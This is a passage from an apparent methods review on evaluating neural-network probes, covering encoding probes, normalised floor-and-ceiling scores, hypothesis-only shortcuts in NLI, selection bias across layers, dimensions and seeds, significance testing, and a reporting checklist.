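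On real drawings, trained models have a greater advantage over untrained ones in these tests than in the linear probe. The middle-sized DINOv3 model had a reverse score of 0.19, compared with 0.02 for its untrained version, and its score for the leading components was 0.26, compared with 0.03. When a probe trained on one drawing style predicted positions in another, its predictions correlated with the true positions at 0.46 on average for the trained model and 0.10 for the untrained one.

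An untrained network can pass the reverse test if the images are simple enough. On dSprites, a set of single shapes on a plain background, the reverse score was 0.61 for the untrained network and 0.09 for the trained one. Position and size cause much of the variation in such images, and an untrained network may stay close to its input. The result also depends on how the properties are coded. On 3D Shapes, the untrained network scored 0.56 higher than the trained one when the researchers coded cyclic properties as points on a circle and left out categories. When they coded every property as a single number, the trained network scored 0.08 higher. A high score therefore doesn't establish that training put a property into the representation, though a low score still counts against the claim that the property dominates it.

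### Encoding probes

The reverse regression can also include several properties at once. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) call this an encoding probe in *Beyond Decodability*. They predict a network's vectors from a full set of features, then remove one group of features at a time and measure how much the explained variance drops.

An encoding probe puts properties on a common scale, which ordinary probes can't do, by measuring how much the unexplained variance in the representation increases when each property is removed. In wav2vec2, a network that processes speech, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but these figures don't show which property matters more to the representation because the two tasks have different labels and difficulty. Removing speaker identity from the encoding probe increased the unexplained variance less than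 removing information about speech sounds did.

The two kinds of probe gave the most different results after further training. In a version of wav2vec2 that the researchers had trained to identify speakers, an ordinary probe still recognised speech sounds in the top layers well above the baseline. But removing speech sounds from the encoding probe's inputs barely changed its error, while removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

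Encoding probes also help separate grammar from word identity, which overlap. Shen and colleagues predicted BERT's vectors from grammatical features and from standard word vectors that ignore context. Removing the grammatical features increased the error, though removing the word vectors increased it more. The grammatical information in BERT's vectors therefore doesn't come only from word identity, at least as far as the word vectors capture it.

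Removing one feature at a time can also understate the importance of correlated features. If two features were exact copies, removing either one would change nothing, so Shen and colleagues also removed pairs of feature groups together. The results depend on how fully each group describes its property. For speech sounds, a probability for every possible sound explained more variance than a single label did.

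An encoding probe has no projection dimension k to choose and no triplet or cosine loss. However, its error gives most weight to the directions with the largest variance, so, like unprojected cosine similarity, it can miss information in low-variance directions.

### Floors and ceilings

A score of 0.8 is impressive if simple features of the input give 0.1, and much less so if they give 0.75. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, turns this into a normalised score. Let T be the target, O some simple information about the input and I the whole input. The best prediction of T from O is the average T among all inputs with the same O, and the error that remains is the variance within those groups. The highest possible R² from O, which Garg calls the floor, is therefore

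floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

where E is the average over inputs. The ceiling has the same formula with I in place of O. A network computes its vectors from the input, so in the long run no probe on those vectors can beat the ceiling. The normalised score is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

It is 0 for a probe that only matches the simple information and 1 for a probe that extracts everything the input offers.

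Garg applied this normalisation to scGPT, a network trained on gene activity in single cells. The probe predicted a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells and partly on sequencing depth, which is roughly how much genetic material the machine read from each cell. On one dataset, the probe's R² was 0.81, the floor from depth alone was 0.60 and the ceiling was 0.97, so the normalised score was (0.81 − 0.60) / (0.97 − 0.60) = 0.57. On another dataset, the R² was 0.57, the floor was 0.13 and the ceiling was again 0.97, so the normalised score was 0.52. The normalised scores are close, which suggests that most of the difference between the raw scores came from the data.

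The same can happen when conditions change. In small networks that Garg trained to combine the results of several studies, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data. The ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, while the normalised score rose from 0.78 to 0.82. R² fell because there was less to find in the new data, not because the representation had become worse.

Garg revisited four influential claims about language models: that Llama 2 represents where places are, that a GPT model trained on Othello games represents the board, that models represent whether a statement is true, and that a chat model represents its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Garg calculated the floors from the input alone, without using a language model.

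| Target | Basis of the floor | Floor | Published or repeated probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | Letter sequences in the name | 0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
| Coordinates within New York City | Letter sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Othello squares as black, white or empty | Who last played each square | 0.80 | 0.74 (linear) |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | Who last played each square | 0.81 | 0.99 (linear) |
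| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | Words and letter sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Attributes of the user | Words and letter sequences | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

The first two rows are R² values and the rest are accuracies. The claim about places holds on a world scale but not within New York, where names often contain a borough or a number. The claim about truth holds for transfer to a new kind of statement, but within the number-comparison datasets the wording alone gives an accuracy of 0.97–0.99, so a high probe score there shows little. The user's attributes are just as easy to read from the conversation, because the models that wrote the conversations were playing users with those attributes. These scores therefore can't establish that the chat model represents its user, although it may still do so.

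In Othello, a move can flip discs that are already on the board. The floor in the table ignores flips, so only a score above it is evidence that the network tracks them. The linear black-and-white probe falls below that floor, but it covers 33% of the gap with a simpler floor of 0.62, based on the square's position and the number of moves so far. Garg therefore recommends choosing which simple information the floor uses before looking at the scores, or reporting several floors.

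A probe can also score below the floor because the network has discarded some of the simple information, even if it has added something else. To test for this, Garg trained linear probes on the move information with and without the network's vectors. Adding the vectors lowered accuracy by 0.001 for black and white and raised it by 0.18 for "mine" and "theirs".

The normalised score is unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. One published probe for the user's education had an accuracy of 0.93 against a floor of 0.97. With the ceiling at 1, this small shortfall gives a score of −1.17. For most of the language-model claims, Garg could not estimate the ceiling and set it to 1, which lowers any positive score. A better text-based predictor would raise the floor.

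Normalising can't help decide which of two models is better on the same data, because both have the same floor and ceiling and their order stays the same. If Nikolaev and Padó's rankings change with k, the normalised rankings change in the same way. A floor can show whether a ranking reflects anything beyond surface cues, but only if it uses the same metric as the probe. A triplet accuracy therefore needs a floor in triplet accuracy.

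### Shuffled premises for triplet and cosine-pair probes

Hewitt and Liang's control does not transfer well to pairs of sentences, because most training sentences don't recur in the test set the way words do. A probe trained on random labels for sentence pairs would therefore score at chance on new pairs, however much it had memorised.

A more serious risk in NLI data is that a classifier can often predict the label from the hypothesis alone. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) traces this to how people write hypotheses. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks". The word "not" is a clue to the label even without the premise. Entailed hypotheses often leave out details such as gender or number, and neutral ones often add a purpose.

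These clues let a model predict many labels without seeing the premise. In *Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023), a small ELECTRA model reached 88.3% on SNLI with both sentences and 69.4% with only the hypothesis, where guessing among three labels would give about 33%. Having language models write the hypotheses doesn't remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in three such datasets. Classifiers trained on one of them did better on the others than on SNLI, so different language models may produce similar clues. *HypoNLI* (2020) lists ways to collect cleaner data, such as several rounds of annotation, but notes that they take more time and money.

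A distance or cosine probe always compares two sentences, but its output may not depend on the premise. Suppose every sentence vector has 1 as its first entry, and its second entry is 1 if the sentence contains a negation and 0 if not. The projection M = (1, −2) maps sentences without a negation to 1 and sentences with a negation to −1. If no premise contains a negation, every premise maps to 1. An entailment without a negation then has a cosine of +1 with any premise, and a contradiction with a negation has a cosine of −1. The cosine-pair loss is zero for these pairs. The triplet is also ordered correctly, because the entailment is at distance 0 from the premise and the contradiction is at distance 2.

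This shortcut needs only one dimension, so it may be another reason why Nikolaev and Padó's cosine-pair probes stopped improving at 16 dimensions. Their best pair accuracy on SNLI was 0.773, on a task made easier by leaving out neutral pairs. A probe that ignored the premise might come fairly close to that accuracy, although the 69.4% came from training a whole network, which is more flexible than a linear map.

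The same clue can also produce different scores in the two settings. Suppose its strength follows bell curves of equal width for entailments and contradictions, and the best threshold classifies 75% of single hypotheses correctly. If a probe instead compares one entailment with one contradiction, it picks the right one 83% of the time, because it has evidence from both. Part of the gap between triplet and pair accuracy could therefore arise without the probe using the premise.

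*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argues that inference should depend on both sentences. Shuffling the premises would test whether a probe's score does. The following procedure is a proposal and still needs testing:

1. Within the training, development and test sets, move each premise's hypotheses to a different premise, and keep their labels.
2. Train a new probe on the shuffled data with the same loss, dimension and training settings, and score it on the shuffled test set.
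3. Repeat this for every k in the sweep, with several different shuffles.

A shuffled premise carries no information about the label, so any above-chance accuracy with shuffled premises must come from the hypotheses. Chance is 50% for triplets and the share of the more common label for pairs. If a triplet probe scored 0.93 with the real premises and 0.80 with shuffled ones, the baseline would be 0.80, and the probe would cover (0.93 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 65% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score.

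Each combination of model, loss and dimension k needs its own control probe. A narrow probe may pick up only a clue, while a wide one may also pick up irrelevant differences between premises, so the control score can change with k. If a plateau appears at the same k with shuffled premises, it probably comes from the clues. OPT 30B beat the encoder models on cosine pairs. If it led by as much with shuffled premises, its advantage could come from how clearly its vectors mark words such as "not".

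Shuffling does not expose every shortcut. Entailments may share more words with their premise than contradictions do, and a probe that measures this overlap uses both sentences without detecting whether one follows from the other. Training the same type of probe on simple word counts would give a second baseline for that case.

### What interventions add

None of these checks can show whether the network uses what its vectors contain. In the earlier example, the second entry of vectors such as (10, 1) and (10, −1) encodes the property. Two networks could both produce these vectors, with the next layer reading only the first entry in one network and only the second in the other. A probe of these vectors would get the same score on both networks, whatever its loss or dimension. If a researcher changes the second entry from 1 to −1 and runs the rest of each network, the output changes only in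 the network that uses the property.

Zhou and colleagues made a causal intervention when they replaced one country's vector with another's. Li and colleagues use a different kind. They find the attention heads (the separate units that carry out attention in each layer) that matter most for a linguistic property, remove them, and measure how well GPT-2 still predicts text.

The results of interventions that use a probe's projection also depend on the probe's dimension. Deleting one direction may leave the property encoded in others, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the network doesn't use the property. Deleting 64 directions may also remove unrelated information, and the output could change for that reason alone. Deleting the same number of randomly chosen directions, ideally ones that account for about as much variance, provides a control.

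## Selecting settings and reporting a comparison

A study that varies the layer, dimension and loss can produce hundreds of scores per model, but readers usually remember one ranking. The rule for turning the scores into a ranking can determine which model comes first. Taking each model's highest score also makes every model look better than it is, and this effect tends to be largest for models with many layers.

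### Fixed dimension, best dimension or whole curve

Researchers can handle the projection dimension k in three ways when they compare models:

- **The same k for every model.** This shows which model does best at a given size, for example in a search system that can store only 64 numbers per sentence. The order may differ at any other size.
- **The best k for each model.** This shows how much this type of probe can get out of each model when the size suits it. It hides how many dimensions each model needed.
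- **The whole curve.** This shows at which sizes each model leads. Reducing the curve to one number requires a decision about how much each size counts.

The table applies these rules to Nikolaev and Padó's last-layer STS scores for BERT-large and T5-large. Which model scores higher depends on k. In the last row, each score is assumed to hold until the next k they tested.

| Rule | BERT | T5 |
|---|---|---|
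| k = 64 for both | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Best k for each | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Average over the ten values of k | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Average over every dimension from 2 to 1,024 | 0.58 | 0.69 |

The two averages differ because each tested size is double the one before. Half of the tested sizes are 32 or less, but sizes up to 32 make up only about 3% of the range.

BERT's score in the last row is low partly because its scores fall above 64 dimensions. A wide probe can always reproduce a narrower one, so a researcher could replace each score with the best score at that size or below. BERT would then lead 0.62 to 0.49 in the average over ten values, and the average over every dimension would be almost tied, at 0.71 to 0.70.

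### Scoring accuracy and complexity together

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, proposed a score for the whole trade-off between a probe's accuracy and its complexity. They trained many probes on the same representation and kept each probe for which no other was both simpler and more accurate. These probes form the Pareto frontier. The score, called the Pareto hypervolume, is the area under the frontier up to a maximum complexity.

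The researchers measured the probe's complexity by the rank of its weight matrix and by the matrix's nuclear norm, which is the sum of the amounts by which the matrix stretches its main directions. As a third measure, they used how accurately the probe could fit its training data after they shuffled the labels.

They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every context. Each cell lists the hypervolume for BERT, then for fastText.

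| Language | Part of speech, nuclear norm | Part of speech, rank | Parsing, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 / 0.86 | 0.78 / 0.76 | 0.45 / 0.35 |
| English | 0.91 / 0.87 | 0.80 / 0.77 | 0.57 / 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.86 / 0.90 | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.51 / 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.80 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.70 | 0.25 / 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.75 / 0.76 | 0.39 / 0.35 |

With the nuclear norm, fastText beats BERT at predicting parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. FastText vectors ignore context, but this task hardly needs it. Looking up each word's most common tag in the training data gives 72–87% accuracy, depending on the language. Parsing needs more context, and BERT leads on it clearly in three languages and narrowly in Turkish. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should probe with harder tasks.

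Measuring complexity by rank instead of nuclear norm also changes the comparison, putting BERT ahead in Basque and Finnish. This may be because the nuclear norm depends on the length of the vectors. If every vector doubles in length, the probe can halve its weights and make the same predictions with half the nuclear norm, while its rank stays the same. Representations with long vectors can therefore seem simpler to read by that measure.

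The same problem may also affect their finding that the simplest probes do best on vectors that encode only a word's identity. The researchers trained those vectors together with the probe, so training could lengthen the vectors and keep the probe's weights small.

If two frontiers cross, the maximum complexity can also affect which one ranks higher. Pimentel and colleagues capped the nuclear norm at 400 and recommend publishing the curves alongside the hypervolume.

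### Choosing the layer and the module

Using the same layer for every model can be as unfair as using the same k. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, probed 25 models on 13 datasets, including STS and NLI. The best layer was early in the network in 61.1% of runs with averaged tokens, but late in 66.8% of runs with the CLS token. A rule such as "always use the last layer" therefore favours one way of pooling over another. Across their encoder experiments, the best layer beat the last by 3.0 points on average.

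Batra and colleagues also tested a formula that picks a layer using the geometry of its vectors. It gained 1.2 of the 3.0 points. Because the formula uses no labels, it can't exploit chance patterns in the test labels.

Researchers can also probe the output of any module within a layer, such as attention or normalisation. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* compares eight such locations per layer, using more than 144,000 linear probes on 15 vision models and nine language models. In vision models, the activation inside the feed-forward network, the part of a layer that processes each token separately, was the best location for 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset. The layer's final output, which most studies probe, was best for 5.9%.

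The probe's location can change which model scores higher. The table shows the accuracy of two vision models of the same size on photographs of aircraft, and the average accuracy of two language models over 24 classification tasks. The fixed alternative is the last layer's activation for the vision models, and a normalisation step 60% of the way through the network for the language models.

| Location | DINOv3 | AIMv2 | Llama 3 3B | Qwen3 8B |
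|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer's output | 78.9 | 74.1 | 58.9 | 57.6 |
| Fixed alternative | 77.1 | 77.9 | 61.1 | 61.1 |
| Best location for each model | 83.0 | 77.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

On average, the fixed alternatives recovered 42% of the gain from the best location in vision and 86% in language. These shares may be too high, because the researchers chose the alternatives after seeing which locations did best on the same data. The activation vectors are also usually longer than the layer's output, so a linear probe on them has more dimensions to use. Part of their advantage in vision may come from these extra dimensions.

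The researchers found the best locations by comparing test accuracies, so part of the resulting gains is due to luck. They describe these gains as upper bounds.

### How much the best score overstates

Suppose every combination of layer and dimension has the same true score, and each measurement adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.02, about the sampling error of the STS correlations. If ten dimensions are tried at each layer, a 12-layer model has 120 combinations and a 48-layer model has 480. The highest of 120 scores is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 480 is about 3.0. The best score therefore overstates the true score by about 0.051 on average for the 12-layer model and 0.060 for the 48-layer model.

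The deeper model gets an advantage of 0.009 without being any better. The best STS scores of Llama 7B, GPT-2 and OPT 30B are only 0.01 apart. RoBERTa leads OPT by only 0.006 on MNLI triplets, but that test set is much larger, and its sampling error of about 0.0035 would reduce the deeper model's advantage to 0.0016. On ANLI's small set of test triplets, the best of 480 independent random guessers would score 0.64 on average.

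Real scores are correlated, because all the probes use the same test sentences and neighbouring layers have similar vectors. If the noise in any two scores has a correlation of ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8, it would be 0.023 for the shallower model and 0.027 for the deeper one, giving the deeper model an advantage of 0.004.

True scores also differ, and a bad combination rarely wins by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), which studies how to choose among proposed changes to a language model, gives a formula that allows for this:

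overstatement = (1 − h²) · σ · κ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ is the expected maximum in standard deviations, which is 2.6 for 120 combinations. If the measured scores have a standard deviation of 0.05 and the noise still has one of 0.02, then h² is 0.84. The overstatement is about 0.021 for 120 combinations and 0.024 for 480.

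The problem is large enough to matter on public leaderboards. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, and estimates that luck accounts for 0.9 points of the top score of 79.2%. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points.

Their method draws many smaller samples of the tasks and finds the winning model in each. It then measures how far that model's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks, and rescales the average excess to the full number of tasks. Each sample includes every model's results on the same tasks, so the method accounts for correlations between the models' scores.

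A researcher could apply the method to a grid of probes by treating each test sentence as a task. Xu and colleagues prove their results for averages of per-task scores, which include accuracy but not Spearman correlation.

### Selecting on separate data

Choosing the layer and dimension on development data, then scoring only that choice on test data, removes most of the bias. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for electrical brain signals, this procedure lowered the best layer's score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer had appeared to beat the network's output, but the layer chosen on development data did worse than the output. In 11 others, the intermediate layer kept its advantage. The largest of these advantages also appeared in an untrained network, so training did not produce it.

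The bias can also be small. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports overstatements of 0.001 to 0.019 per task. Early runs probed every fourth layer, which gave deeper models an advantage because they had more layers to choose from, so the researchers switched to 12 evenly spaced layers for every model. They also divided the data into three parts and, for each part, used the layer that did best on the other two. These two steps remove both the advantage and the overstatement with little extra work.

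When data are scarce, nested cross-validation can choose the settings on an inner round of splits and score them on an outer round, using data that played no part in the choice. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses it to choose a dimension from 1 to 16 for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. For Qwen2-7B, the nested AUC was 0.905, compared with 0.910 for a fixed dimension of 8. For GPT-2 Large, the figures were 0.788 and 0.761. This shows that fixing the dimension did not inflate the results much, but it doesn't show how much reporting the highest score across all the dimensions would have inflated them.

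Choosing a setting on data separate from the test set can still favour one probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) selects a layer by cross-validation on the training data, using a probe based on the difference between class averages. Comparing several kinds of probe at that layer gives this one a small advantage.

Permutation tests can check whether the best score beats chance. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) shuffles the labels and repeats the whole fitting procedure 200 times for each layer. To also account for a search over layers and dimensions, each repetition would have to try every combination of layer and dimension and keep the best score.

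Researchers who choose a setting after seeing the results should say so, as *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* does for the setting in its main analysis.

### Architecture and random seeds

The seed, which sets a probe's random starting values, is another setting to choose. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of seed and architecture. They trained each architecture with 100 seeds on each of 12 yes-or-no tasks, using vectors from the language model Gemma 2 9B. The best architecture was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. With the median seed, it had an AUC of 0.933, which was 0.109 higher than the linear probe's 0.824. The best seed beat the median seed by only 0.011 on average.

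Most of that gap probably comes from training rather than architecture. The researchers note that they had tuned their training settings for much larger probes. In another summary of the same experiments, the attention probe has a median AUC of 0.975 and the linear probe 0.814, while logistic regression from an earlier study reaches 0.944. The attention probe leads this better linear probe by 0.031, which is about three times the effect of the seed rather than ten times.

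Kramár and colleagues also trained probes on the vectors of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Across ten combinations of architecture and scoring method, the seed with the lowest test error beat the median seed by 0.021 on average. The seed with the lowest validation error beat the median seed by only 0.008. So someone who picked seeds by test error would have reported almost three times the gain from picking them by validation error. Noise may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers deliberately made the test data unlike the validation data.

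One study compared two architectures by giving each the same number of attempts. It simulated training 100 seeds of each, picking the best on validation data and comparing the test errors. The probe it selected beat both linear baselines in every simulation, but beat a probe from an automated search in only 51% of them. The same approach would work for language models if each model's probe were chosen from the same number of layers, dimensions and seeds.

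### How much data a comparison needs

When two probes answer the same test items, the items on which only one is right show whether a difference could be chance. Let b be the number that only the first probe gets right and c the number that only the second gets right. McNemar's test computes

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level.

On SNLI, ELECTRA led RoBERTa by about 13 triplets. With b − c = 13, the lead is significant only if the two probes disagree on at most 43 triplets. Each probe made roughly 200 errors, so they would have to share about 183 of them.

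Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this test in *On the data requirements of probing* to find out how much data a comparison needs. They aimed for a power of 0.8, meaning the test detects a real difference 80% of the time. On a task about verb tense, 1,024 test sentences were too few to tell BERT from GloVe (a set of fixed word vectors), but 4,096 were enough.

They also propose estimating the required number of training examples from a small pilot study. The estimate is the number at which a theoretical bound on the probe's error falls to half the difference between the two scores. For BERT and GloVe, the estimates ranged from about 158,000 to 4.6 million, depending on the pilot. The smallest is almost ten times the 16,384 that proved sufficient. The estimate grows with the inverse square of the difference, so it is huge if the difference in the pilot happens to be small.

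More data may not settle a comparison. On a task about swapped words, Zhu and colleagues could not detect a difference between logistic regression and a small neural network even with about 16,000 test sentences. In such cases, reporting an interval for the difference is more useful than running a larger study, because it shows how big the difference could still be.

McNemar's test doesn't apply to Spearman correlations, so for STS a researcher can repeatedly resample the test pairs with replacement, recompute both models' correlations each time and take the difference. For NLI, they should resample premises rather than individual triplets, because triplets that share a premise are not independent.

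### A reporting checklist

Making everyone use the same setting would not remove the disagreement between analyses. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), a study of circuits (the parts of a network that researchers think produce a behaviour), conclusions changed between defensible analyses at a rate of 0.73. Standardising the most influential choice lowered that rate by only 0.14.

The alternative is to publish every result. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026) does this for a social science study with 960 combinations of decisions, using specification curves. These plots sort the results by size and mark the choices behind each one.

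*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that probing studies report control tasks, trends across layers, and stability across seeds and data splits. The checklist below adds the probe's loss and dimension. Its example is an invented study of four language models, A to D.

| Report | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Which model's vectors best support a linear probe for entailment? |
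| Settings fixed in advance | SNLI without neutral pairs; averaged tokens; 12 evenly spaced layers per model; k = 2, 4, 8, …, 256; triplet loss on cosines and cosine-pair loss; the same search over learning rates for every model |
| Selection rule | Layer, k and learning rate chosen on development data, separately for each model and loss |
| Full grid | Training and test scores for all 192 combinations of layer, k and loss per model |
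| Seeds and intervals | Averages over five seeds; 95% intervals from drawing 3,000 test premises with replacement |
| Controls | With shuffled premises, all four models score 0.70–0.72 on triplets and 0.64–0.66 on pairs |
| Agreement between losses | Spearman correlation of 0.4 between the two rankings; four of six pairs of models in the same order |

The selected probes give these test accuracies:

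| Model | Triplet loss | Cosine-pair loss |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.93 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| D | 0.86 | 0.70 |

The intervals for differences between models are about ±0.009 for triplets and ±0.012 for pairs. A rank correlation over only four models is coarse, so the study should also list which models changed order. A beats B and C on triplets but loses to both on pairs. In the full grid, D comes last at every k under the triplet loss, and at every k except 2 under the cosine-pair loss.

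A suitable conclusion would be: "On SNLI without neutral pairs, linear probes with 4 to 256 dimensions were less accurate on D than on A, B or C under both losses. A did best with the triplet loss, while B and C did best with the cosine-pair loss." The results don't support ranking B above C under both losses, because B's lead of 0.01 on pairs is within the margin of error.
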